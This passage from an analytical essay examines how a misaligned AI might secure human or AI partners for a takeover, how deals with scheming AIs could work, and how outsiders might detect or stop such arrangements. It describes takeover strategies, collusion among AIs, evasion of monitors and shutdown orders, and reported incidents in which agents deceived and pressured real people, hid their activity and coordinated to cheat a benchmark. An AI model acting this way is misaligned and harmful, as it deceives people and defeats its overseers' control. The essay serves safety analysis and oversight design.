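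Fear of a rival could work in a similar way. Suppose two governments both think there is a 75% chance that the AI will keep its word. Each requires at least an 80% chance to accept the bargain if it expects the other to refuse, but only 72% if it expects the other to accept. The AI would then only have to persuade each government that the other was about to accept. The governments could guard against this by talking to each other, but rivals often do that badly.

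*q* is the hardest number to estimate. An AI needs its partner less as it approaches self-sufficiency, so a far-sighted partner should ask how the AI will behave then rather than how it behaves now. Years of good conduct would be weak evidence. Suppose half of all AIs that make such offers are faithful, and the other half cooperate perfectly until they are strong enough to stop. After five good years with an AI, the partner would still have only a 50% chance of being with a faithful one.

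The best argument for a higher *q* is Shulman's point that the AI would give up little by keeping its word. If its economy grew a thousandfold, it could give its partner an amount equal to the whole original economy by handing over 0.1% of its output. But this removes only one motive for betrayal. The AI might still want the partner's land, or worry that people left in charge of a country could build a rival AI, and by then the partner would have no way to punish it for breaking the bargain.

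An AI negotiating with several governments would have reason to protect its reputation by treating its first partner well, because the others would be watching. It would lose this reason once it had all the partners it needed.

### The conquest of Mexico

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, intending to conquer an Aztec empire of several million people. By the final assault on its capital, Tenochtitlán, in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies. The best-known allies were the Tlaxcalans, who had sheltered Cortés after the Aztecs drove him out of the capital with heavy losses. The Spanish later subjugated their allies too, violating the treaties they had signed.

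In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, the AI forecaster Kokotajlo (2020) uses this story to challenge the assumption that an AI would need overwhelming superiority to take over. He adds Francisco Pizarro's conquest of Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque's capture of Indian Ocean ports for Portugal. In all three cases, he argues, a tiny force with only somewhat better technology and diplomacy beat much larger ones. The conquerors knew little about the places they invaded and often fought among themselves.

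In a talk the same year, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described military takeover as a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey you. A conqueror can start small, because each victory brings allies who can fight in the next battle. The equivalent with AI might be a war in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers somehow end up in charge.

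Several readers, including Matthew Barnett, objected that disease had decided the outcome of the Spanish conquests. Smallpox devastated the Aztecs during the war. In Peru, it killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, which led to a civil war over the succession. Europeans had far more immunity than the people they conquered. In much of Africa, where they lacked this advantage, they made few large conquests until the late nineteenth century. If disease was the main cause of the Spanish victories, we can learn little from them about clever diplomacy.

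Kokotajlo first limited his claim to "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew that limit after reading three long histories. Plague played no part in Afonso's success, and Cortés had won important allies before smallpox reached the Aztecs. The epidemic struck both sides, since nearly all of Cortés's soldiers were Mexican. Kokotajlo added that even an empire that had lost 90% of its strength would have been far stronger on paper than a few hundred Spaniards. Barnett thought this underestimated the damage, because a society that loses most of its people may also lose its chain of command and stop functioning.

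Kokotajlo has the better argument about how Cortés found allies, because the timing fits. The disease argument is stronger on what happened to the allies later, as epidemics went on killing them while sparing most of the Spaniards, and more Spaniards kept arriving. No Tlaxcalan leader could have predicted this shift in power in 1519. A government dealing with an AI would have plenty of warning that its partner was likely to grow stronger, so the Tlaxcalans' acceptance is only weak evidence that such a government would accept.

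The allies also had good reasons of their own. A reader who replied to Kokotajlo, citing the history *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, pointed out that native people belonged to many mutually hostile groups, which looked for allies against each other and tried to balance whichever local power was strongest. To a city the Aztecs threatened, the Spaniards may have looked like one more such ally. In the formula, *r* was well below zero, since refusing Cortés meant facing the Aztecs without him.

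The allies got some of what they wanted. The Aztec empire fell, and the Tlaxcalans had favoured status and better treatment under Spanish rule. The Spaniards at first left most local rulers in place, worked through the existing systems of tribute and forced labour, and took a very long time to gain more direct control. A local ruler who sided with Cortés might therefore have done quite well personally, while later generations bore most of the loss.

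The formula treats betrayal as a single event, so it leaves out this kind of slow decline. An AI could keep most of its promises for years while its partner lost the ability to object, and there might never be an obvious moment to resist. Resisting late is also hard. In Peru, the Spaniards ruled through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca, who escaped and raised a rebellion. His forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the capital.

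Cortés also had Spanish rivals. His expedition was illegal, and the Spanish governor sent a force twice its size to arrest him. Cortés surprised and defeated that force, then took the survivors into his own army. Pizarro's side later fought a civil war. Such rivalries could in principle have helped local people, who could have given their support to whichever conqueror offered more and changed sides if he broke his word.

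If several misaligned AIs competed for the same government's help, they might have to deliver more of what they promised in advance. However, each might also act sooner to stop another from taking power first. Being able to choose among them would not protect the government if they all intended to rule it eventually.

### Whether misaligned AIs would ally with one another

Human partners could benefit from such competition, and AIs could police one another, only if the AIs really competed. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that they would sooner work together, even with incompatible goals. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human abilities.)

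Some of its arguments apply to AIs far more capable than people. Such systems might reason so similarly that each could predict the others and cooperate without communicating. They might also learn to specify their goals exactly, then jointly build a successor that pursued a weighted mixture of those goals. Humans couldn't join that agreement, because we can't yet specify our own values exactly or check whether a system has them.

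Its simplest argument, which assumes no exotic technology, is that powerful parties usually talk to each other more often, and with better understanding, than they talk to the weak. For example, two hostile industrial nations might want to colonise a tribe's land, and a clever member of the tribe might offer to help one nation trap the other. But the two nations meet constantly to negotiate over other matters, in meetings the tribe can't attend. The plan could leak there, and the second nation could make the first a better offer, so that the two settle at the tribe's expense. If AIs can exchange a thousand messages in the time it takes a person to write one, people could be in the tribe's position.

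The first reader to reply argued the opposite: AIs that seek power for different purposes are misaligned with each other as well as with us, and those that partly share human values would naturally form a coalition around humanity. The reader compared this with the Second World War, in which the Allies shared a commitment to democracy, while the Axis powers allied out of necessity and would almost certainly have fought each other had they won. The conquistadors support this argument only in part, because they turned on one another but still conquered Mexico and Peru.

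A conspiracy of AIs would also be vulnerable to informers. If each of 20 AIs independently had a 5% chance of reporting the others, the chance that at least one would do so would be 64%. Copies of the same model are not independent, though, so all 20 might make the same choice.

*Let’s compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* suggests that whether an AI would find it easier to deal with humans or with other AIs depends on how capable the AIs are. An AI with roughly human abilities that can't take over, even with the help of every other existing AI, could ally with humans or with future AIs. Humans are easier to deal with because they can talk to it and make it promises, whereas it knows almost nothing about future AIs. But if AIs above human level already exist and could take over together, an alliance among them is much more likely, because they may be able to communicate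 secretly, know how the others were trained, and perhaps bind themselves to an agreement by changing their own code.

This distinction seems right, and it means an AI would find other AIs hardest to rely on when it most needs human partners. Even reliable AI allies couldn't replace human ones then, because they couldn't do the physical work either.

A government thinking about sheltering an AI has one more reason to refuse if AIs might be allied with each other. The government might want the AI as a weapon against a neighbour that relies on its own AI. If the two AIs were secretly cooperating, neither country would get the protection it expected.

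### Offering the AI a better deal

People could also compete for the AI's cooperation, since an AI that would bargain with a foreign government might also bargain with its own developer. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs* proposes two kinds of compensation. An AI that admits it is misaligned would get something immediately, such as computing time in a secure environment or money for a cause it favours. An AI that cooperated when it could have helped other AIs take over would get much more later, once people had solved alignment and could check what it had done.

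The proposal includes a condition for when an AI should cooperate. Let *C* be the compensation's value to the AI, *T* the value to it of an AI takeover, *H* the chance that humans stay in control even if it works against them, and *D* the amount by which working against them reduces their chance of keeping control. The AI does better by cooperating if

*CH* > (*T* − *C*)*D*.

Suppose an AI values a takeover at 1 and the compensation at 0.3. If humans would have an 80% chance of keeping control even with the AI working against them (*H*), and its efforts would lower their chance by 5 percentage points (*D*), the left side is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and the right side is 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035, so the AI should cooperate. For a stronger AI, *H* might be 30% and *D* 60 percentage points. The left side is then 0.09 and the right side 0.42, so the AI should refuse.

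The weaker AI doesn't need to trust people much. *C* is multiplied by the probability it assigns to people keeping their promise, and in this example cooperating is still the better choice if that probability is above about 20%. The human partner in the earlier table needed 80%, because it would lose far more from betrayal than it would gain from the AI's reward. But the formula leaves out the risk that a developer responds to an AI's confession by retraining it or shutting it down.

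Other AIs could make offers too, which might start a bidding war. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs* expects the bidding to have limits. If an AI can raise humanity's chance of keeping control by only 1 percentage point, people should never offer it more than 1% of the future.

*Making deals with early schemers* (2025), from the safety organisation Redwood Research, considers deals with "early schemers", AIs that secretly work against their developers but have less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Early schemers expect to be replaced soon by more capable models, which may have different goals. An early schemer could help a later AI in the hope of a reward, but the two can't agree on terms in advance. Redwood Research compares this to betraying a besieged city in the hope that the conquering army will be grateful, which traitors have not always found it to be.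 Humans have an advantage over later AIs as partners because they already exist and can negotiate openly.

Such a deal could also weaken an AI's motive for seeking outside partners by giving it another way to get some of what it wanted. The offer would be most useful shortly before a developer replaces or inspects a model, when the AI has the most reason to escape.

In exchange, the AI might demonstrate its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research, or report security holes and the signals its copies use to conspire. These are much easier to check than a promise not to attempt a takeover. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* therefore expects the most from buying evidence of misalignment. But an AI might confess and have no evidence that would convince a sceptic, as a reply to *Making deals with early schemers* points out. The reply suggests paying something for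 the confession and more for proof.

Experiments have tested only modest versions of such a bargain. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes one in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks it didn't want to do. In some cases they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. They wanted to see whether this would stop it from deceiving them. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers did donate $4,000. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than letting it take its objections directly to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. The result suggests that an AI may respond to a credible way to object, but it is poor evidence about what a scheming AI would accept as payment.

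Paying for confessions might also backfire. Transformer points out that an AI offered $5,000 for each piece of evidence of its past schemes could conclude that it should scheme and save the evidence to sell. It is also unclear who is making the deal, since an agreement reached in one conversation with a model may not bind the model in the thousands of others running at the same time. Researchers also disagree about whether models want anything. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood Research, thinks they could work without an answer to that question, as long as the AI acts as though it can make deals.

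### Making a developer's promise believable

An AI would have good reason to doubt its developer's offer. Developers test models with invented situations, and they control nearly everything a model learns. According to *A taxonomy of barriers*, they can implant plausible false beliefs by training a model on tens of thousands of made-up documents. An AI might therefore suspect that a generous offer was a trick to make it confess.

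Even if the offer were real, the AI would have trouble holding on to its payment. Without legal standing, it couldn't sue anyone who took the money back. *A taxonomy of barriers* therefore favours rewards that the AI can verify and use quickly, and that humans can't take back. A foreign government that offered an AI money or shelter would have the same credibility problem, because the AI couldn't take the government to court for breaking its word.

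Redwood Research proposes a foundation that would hold the AI's payment. Its trustees would have a legal duty to represent the AI's interests, except where doing so would be illegal or dangerous to humanity. The AI would then have to trust mainly the foundation rather than the company that wanted its confession. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had better tools for judging whether the AI had cooperated. The delay would give the AI a reason to keep its side of the deal, since it would be paid only if humans were still in control. It would not appeal to an AI that wanted its reward now.

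The other approach is to limit when developers lie. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden suggests that developers never deceive AIs about deals, reserve a special string of text for true statements, and compensate AIs for harm they suffer by helping people, especially if someone deceived them. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns these suggestions into a policy a company could adopt.

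Under the draft, only a few designated employees could use the honesty tags. The company would filter the tags out of everything users typed, log each use and publish a compliance report every quarter. The training data would include records of how the policy had worked in practice, including violations, so that later models could judge whether the company kept its word. The company would also save the weights of every model it deployed, which would allow it to pay those models later.

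The draft has gaps, some of which Forethought acknowledges. It doesn't specify how a company could change the policy, and an AI has little reason to trust a promise that its maker can quietly withdraw. It offers only a broad statement of intent on compensation. An AI might still suspect that its developer had faked the policy and all the records, though Forethought thinks advanced models might be able to tell real online discussions from invented ones. *A taxonomy of barriers* adds that an AI doing AI research inside a company would know a good deal about how hard such a deception would be.

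Companies may also lack the authority to promise what an AI wants. A developer can offer computing time or money, but it can't commit future governments to honouring an AI's property rights, let alone give away a share of the future. A reader of *A taxonomy of barriers* objected that technology companies have no right to negotiate for their own country, much less for humanity. Its author agreed, and would welcome governments negotiating instead if they took the risk seriously. Governments could make larger promises, but elected officials might find it hard to defend paying a system that had been working against the public.

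Complete honesty would also limit safety research, because developers could no longer run many tests of how an AI behaves when it thinks it can get away with something. Finnveden suggests that developers should not fake their own offers of payment or those of well-meaning outsiders, but could reasonably test AIs with false offers from criminals or foreign adversaries. A misaligned AI would then have more reason to believe an offer from its developer than one from a criminal or foreign adversary.

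## Secrecy, weak oversight and the risk of exposure

Even if an AI and its partner trusted each other, other people might find out about the arrangement and end it. The risk depends partly on secrecy, meaning outsiders can't see in, and partly on weak oversight, meaning insiders don't check what is going on. An organisation can have one without the other.

The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme from the rest of the world but watched it closely itself. Slides from the University of Maryland (2019) list a Military Industrial Commission responsible for overseeing all aspects of the programme. By contrast, a company in an open country may publish its accounts and answer reporters' questions while AI agents run its purchasing and nobody reads their logs.

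Secrecy matters most when a partner knows it is helping a misaligned AI. A government that deliberately sheltered one would have to hide this from other states, and leaks or defectors could expose it. Its own inspectors would not threaten the deal if its leaders had ordered it. An unwitting partner has no secret to keep, so journalists could visit it freely, and it would go on serving the AI until somebody asked what the AI was doing. Audits are therefore a better way to find unwitting partners than leaks or defectors.

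Strict oversight would also hinder an official who dealt with an AI behind the leader's back. But a security service that is good at watching people may be bad at watching software. If the service uses an AI to read everyone's messages, it relies on that AI to report any that incriminate it.

People review an AI agent's work less critically as it proves useful, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up, according to *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026). The paper drew on interviews with 14 specialists in AI, security and investigation. In one of its examples, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was supposed to fix a routine bug in December 2025, but instead deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

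*AI Integrity* points out that companies work hard to prevent outages, which cost them revenue and customers, but give much less attention to whether somebody has tampered with a system. A misaligned AI that kept everything running would not give its host the warning that an outage does.

### How many people can keep a secret

For a knowing ally, the number of people who know is a danger in itself. The physicist Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, proposed a simple formula for this. Let *N* be the number of people who know the secret, *p* the chance that any one of them gives it away in a given year, on purpose or by accident, and *t* the number of years. The chance of exposure is

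1 − exp(−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*)).

The chance that nobody leaks in a year is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the inner bracket is the chance that somebody does. Grimes treats this as the average number of leaks per year, and the exponential turns it into the chance of at least one leak in *t* years. The table gives results for five years, using his lowest and highest estimates of *p*.

| People who know | *p* = 4 in a million | *p* = 245 in a million |
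|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 99% |
| 50,000 | 60% | 99% |

The estimates come from three American scandals: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance of internet users, the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left black men with syphilis untreated, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and calculated *p* from that. He put the number of people involved at 30,000 over six years for PRISM, 6,700 over 25 years for Tuskegee and 500 over six years for the FBI. PRISM and Tuskegee each give about 4 in a million, and the FBI case gives 245 in a million. He used the lowest figure in his calculations to favour the conspirators.

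The headcounts are mostly guesses. The 30,000 is the agency's entire staff, and the science writer Robbins objects in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (2017) that the real number could have been hundreds or even tens. If 300 people knew about PRISM, *p* would be a hundred times higher. Robbins also points out that all three secrets came out and that nobody has data on the ones that held. Leaving those out would make *p* too high. Grimes concedes that this bias may exist but thinks his inflated headcounts more than offset it. He may be right, but three cases are too few to tell.

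The original paper also contained a mathematical error. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, nmrqip (2016) pointed out that some of the paper's curves showed the chance of exposure falling as conspirators died, as if an exposed secret could become secret again. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) replaced the equation for groups that change in size. The formula above, for groups of constant size, still stands.

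For very large groups, the model's results also depend oddly on whether time is counted in years or weeks. In the 2016 paper, which uses years, a conspiracy of 714,000 people takes 3.17 years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, used weeks, and about 887,000 people reached 95% in 45 weeks. The extra people account for hardly any of that difference. The formula caps the average number of leaks at one per period, however many people know, so shorter periods allow more leaks. For 50,000 people over five years, the results are similar, at 60% with yearly steps and 63% with weekly ones.

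The formula gives little reason to expect that a small group would be exposed, which is its most important limit for judging an AI's partners. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, the philosopher Ross calculates that 100 conspirators would have only about a 4% chance of exposure in 100 years. He adds that conspirators have strong reasons to keep quiet, including the risk of prison, lost income and threats from the others.

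*N* also counts only the people who know the secret. If a data centre employs 2,000 people and five of them know who the customer is, *N* is five. A state that told its officials and engineers about its AI ally would soon have too many people who know to keep the secret, but a small firm might never reach that point. Investigators who wait for a leak will therefore tend to catch the partners where the most people know and miss the rest.

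They can raise *p*, though. As long as leaks are rare, making each insider ten times as likely to speak has the same effect as having ten times as many insiders. For 1,000 insiders over five years, it raises the chance of exposure from 2% to 18%. Legal protection for whistleblowers would help, as would asylum for officials who flee a state that is sheltering an AI. The formula leaves out workers who don't know the secret but can still report things that look odd, and anything outsiders might discover by themselves.

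### Covert programmes that lasted, and what exposed others

The Soviet biological weapons programme is hard to reconcile with the formula. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) describes how the Soviet leadership set up an organisation called Biopreparat in 1973 and 1974, soon after signing the treaty that banned such weapons. At its height, Biopreparat had 52 sites and probably at least 50,000 employees, and the defence ministry's facilities may have had another 15,000. The programme's first major defector, the institute director Vladimir Pasechnik, did not leave until 1989.

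With 50,000 people and Grimes's lowest *p*, the chance of exposure passes one half in less than four years, and the chance of lasting 15 years is about 6%. But most of the staff may not have known enough to count. The Federation of American Scientists cites an estimate of more than 40,000 workers, of whom 9,000 were scientists. If only those 9,000 counted, the chance of lasting 15 years would be 58%. Zilinskas (2016) writes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia* that even Biopreparat's managers lacked clearance to know about top-level decisions. Soviet citizens also couldn't easily leave the country or talk to a free press, so *p* was probably lower than in the American cases.

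The secret also lasted because other countries had stopped looking. After the United States gave up its own programme in 1969 and the treaty followed, Western governments closed intelligence desks and cut budgets. Even after anthrax escaped in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, a senior British official called the threat of biological weapons "nebulous". Pasechnik then revealed a programme ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

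Even then, exposure was gradual. A British and American team secretly visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991. A second senior defector, Kanatjan Alibekov, left in 1992, the year President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted that the programme had existed. Zilinskas notes in an earlier article that the public didn't learn Pasechnik's name until 1994. Davis writes that Britain and the United States were still challenging Russia about continuing offensive work in 1993. A four-year delay may be tolerable with a weapons programme, but an AI that was building its own factories could be much harder to stop after that long.

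Insiders also made all three of Grimes's American cases public. Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed PRISM in 2013. Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study in 1972, several years after others had begun to question its ethics, although the doctors had been publishing results in medical journals for decades. Frederic Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors at the FBI between 1992 and 1997, which they ignored. The last two cases were mainly failures of oversight, since people with the power to act could have known and did nothing. A developer or ministry that wants to hear about a misaligned AI early should therefore decide in advance who has to respond to a worried employee, and how soon.

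Suspicion of a closed state can also be wrong. Iraq ran a secret biological weapons programme for years, and Davis reported in 1999 that United Nations inspectors had no confidence that it had stopped. After the 2003 invasion, American-led investigators searched the country and found no stockpiles. If a government refused inspections, its rivals might wrongly believe it was sheltering an AI and attack. Even a government with nothing to hide would therefore have a reason to let inspectors in.

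### What outsiders could watch

In one respect, an AI's partner would be harder to hide than a small circle of conspirators, because AI needs hardware. Bollinger and colleagues examine how people outside governments and AI companies could use public information to detect an AI that had escaped control. They list 12 kinds of trace and consider two situations. In one, an AI agent leaves its developer and gathers money and computing power. In the other, an institution gives an agent legitimate access to its systems, and the agent goes beyond what anyone intended. They think AI already has the abilities needed for the second situation, and that this situation is harder to detect from outside because all the access is authorised.

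Analysts can follow the construction of large data centres in commercial satellite images and look for unusual flows of energy. A site with 100,000 AI chips uses as much electricity as a sizeable town, so it needs a large grid connection or its own power station. Analysts can use these signs to detect a site but not to determine what is running there, and as more companies build such sites, each new one will attract less attention.

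**Chip shipments.** Very few companies make advanced AI chips, so regulators could compare sales records with the data centres that owners have declared. The records would have to be very accurate, because if makers shipped 10 million chips in a year, losing track of 1% would leave enough to fill a 100,000-chip site. The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in 2025, would go further by requiring exported chips to include a way to verify their location. This kind of tracking works best on new chips, since millions of older ones are already in use.

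**Procurement and hiring.** Government purchasing records, company filings and job advertisements could show that an institution was drifting. Bollinger and colleagues would look for orders going to fewer and fewer suppliers, budgets that no longer match the stated strategy, and contract changes that keep widening an AI system's role. In their hypothetical example, a defence ministry's logistics AI shifts purchases for six months and gives acceptable explanations when asked. The ministry discovers the resulting weaknesses only when it has to fight. Many of these records go back decades, so analysts can compare an institution's behaviour before and after it adopted AI. Bollinger and colleagues rate this evidence as easy to collect but only moderately useful. A ministry might also switch suppliers to save money.

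User reports are a fourth source. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched more than 183,000 publicly shared transcripts of conversations with AI systems and found 698 credible incidents related to scheming.

Real cases would be rare, which is a problem for all these methods. Suppose investigators screen 10,000 organisations, two of which are helping a misaligned AI, and their method flags 90% of guilty organisations and 1% of innocent ones. They should expect about 100 false alarms and at most two real finds. If they then check the flagged organisations for a second, independent sign that is equally accurate, they are left with about one false alarm and one or two real finds. Combining power, chip and purchasing data therefore helps much more than perfecting any one of them, as long as the signs are independent, which they may not be, since a legitimate new data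 centre would show up in all three.

The specialists whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed had most confidence in network traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models. The public can't see this traffic, and the companies that can are mostly under no duty to look for misaligned AI or to share what they find. Bollinger and colleagues therefore recommend legal access for oversight bodies, compulsory incident reporting like that in aviation and nuclear safety, and an international monitoring organisation not funded by the AI industry. In June 2026 they had no confirmed case on which to test their methods, so nobody knows how well the methods would work.

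### Whether officials could still stop what they found

Exposure only helps if somebody can still act on it. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, consider how a government could lose control of important computers that it has the legal right to switch off and may still own. This could happen if AI agents ran the scheduling, security and identity-check systems through which officials give orders, and the officials had no independent way to restore control.

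In one model, the executive has lawfully stopped a dangerous AI workload, and five AI agents manage the computers it ran on. No agent can restart the workload alone, but 10 of the 31 possible groups of one or more agents can. For example, a scheduling agent classes the workload as critical and makes a standby copy, which the order to stop doesn't cover. A second agent, which keeps critical services running, then starts the copy. Both agents follow their own rules and need no plan or shared goal. In another combination, the order loses its effect while the record that officials consult still shows that the system accepted it.

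An inspector who tested each agent separately, starting from normal conditions, would find nothing wrong. Sahoo and Shenk recommend testing what the agents can do together. They also find that a stop lasts only if it applies to later copies and the workload stays off whenever the enforcement system fails. This also blocks some legitimate restarts. Officials also need a separate backup route that doesn't use the same login system, power supply or staff as the agents.

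Sahoo and Shenk worked this out by hand for one invented system, without an experiment, and their agents don't learn or plan. Their model shows what a set of permissions would allow, but doesn't measure how often such failures happen. As noted earlier, a government sheltering an AI would start out with the power to disconnect it. The model shows how the government could lose that power through a series of reasonable decisions about reliability, without the AI breaking any rule. A system with no independent backup can obey every order for years, so a government would learn little from its good record and more from practising a real shutdown.

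An AI system can also remain fully under the control of some people while the lawful government has lost control of it. Sahoo and Shenk give a faction or a computing provider as examples of who might keep control. Outside investigators who saw the system obeying somebody's orders might mistakenly conclude that nothing was wrong.

### Assessors and auditors inside AI companies

Public signals reveal least about an AI that stays with its host, the case Shulman considers central. In late 2026, the leading AI companies began to let outsiders look for such problems from inside the companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, the kind of access Anthropic employees have. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though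 it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

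An earlier test suggests that such access is worth having. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reports that two outside researchers spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents. They found several ways an agent could have avoided monitoring. When they began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, although models can pick up unintended goals at this stage of training. OpenAI says in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that it now monitors every such run for its most capable models.

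Audits are also spreading through the agreement with the White House that Reuters reported, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The commitments are voluntary, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the first auditors may start work before they know what to check against. The European Union has stronger powers because the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models itself and fine companies that break the rules, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026).

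Assessors who depend on a company's permission may hesitate to embarrass it, and an agreed scope can leave out the part of the company where the problem is. Publishing the scope along with the findings would at least let readers see what the assessors did not examine. Assessors who test models one at a time and never look at how a company's agents work together could also miss the kind of failure that Sahoo and Shenk describe.

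The largest gap in these arrangements is that they cover companies that develop AI or make its chips, and many possible partners do neither. A ministry, a logistics firm or the owner of a small data centre has no resident assessor. *AI Integrity* recommends that AI developers use strict access controls and logs that nobody can alter afterwards. Ordinary organisations could adopt both, but someone who doesn't rely on the AI would need to read the logs. Companies that rent out computers could also check who their customers are, as banks have to. An AI can't sign a contract in its own name, so the check would lead to a person, and investigators could ask that person who was paying them.

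## What AI systems have done with people so far

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well AI agents could break into a simulated computer network. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times. It left internet access on and turned off the filters that normally block misuse, to see the most the models could do. In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the test and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

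In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, where anyone can suggest changes but a maintainer must approve them. The agent researched the maintainers, then created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer for approval. When somebody publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the change. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases the agent came close to succeeding and that stopping it depended on people being alert.

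If the trick had worked, the maintainer would have been an unwitting partner only long enough to approve one change. The agent picked someone with the access it needed, and nothing suggests that it sought a longer relationship.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. That rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, where the filters are on. AISI had misconfigured some of the tasks, so the agent wrongly believed it had to go beyond the rules to succeed. But in other runs it went beyond the rules even though it had everything it needed.

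### The October replays

During the test, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If it was simply mistaken, correcting the mistake should have stopped it. To check this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, used a simulation to replay the moment before the attack. An agent on a long task periodically summarizes its work so far. The researchers added to that summary up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

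After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Telling it not to attack therefore worked much better than giving it evidence, but not reliably. Five of the six other models in this experiment also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people.

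Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", probably because its training had rewarded finishing tasks. For example, it noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and concluded that the maintainer must be an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too. Every argument that the researchers classed as clearly invalid supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning may accept such arguments. In a separate incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour for this reason.

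The researchers then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
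| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column matters as much as the rates. GPT-5.5 never attacked, mainly because it ran into difficulties or expected to, so it might attack if the job were easier. The low rates for Anthropic's newer models are encouraging but hard to interpret, because those models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that their behaviour was being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs. GPT-6 Astra usually wrote that its results were fabricated, so its 32% rate may not reflect what it would do on the real internet.

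### Agents that recruited other agents

The same month, a much larger group of agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Many had tasks they could not complete by the permitted method. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave each other messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 took part in the attack, mostly to learn how the benchmark was scored so that they could cheat.

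Their organisation was elaborate. One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and made some agents "recruiters", who were to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to run experiments that would probably ruin their chance of passing. When one agent agreed to such an experiment and then tried to put it off, another told it that it had already spoiled its score, that the result would "save hundreds" and that it should honour its commitment. The reluctant agent seems to have run the experiment.

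The recruiters looked for agents with little to lose. A misaligned AI might choose human partners on the same basis, since a leader about to lose power also needs the least persuading. The parallel is loose, though, because about 95% of the agents were copies of one internal OpenAI model, their goals were already much the same, and some volunteered out of what they described as altruism. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. The incident shows that near-identical agents can cooperate on a large scale, but it is weak evidence about whether AIs with incompatible goals would.

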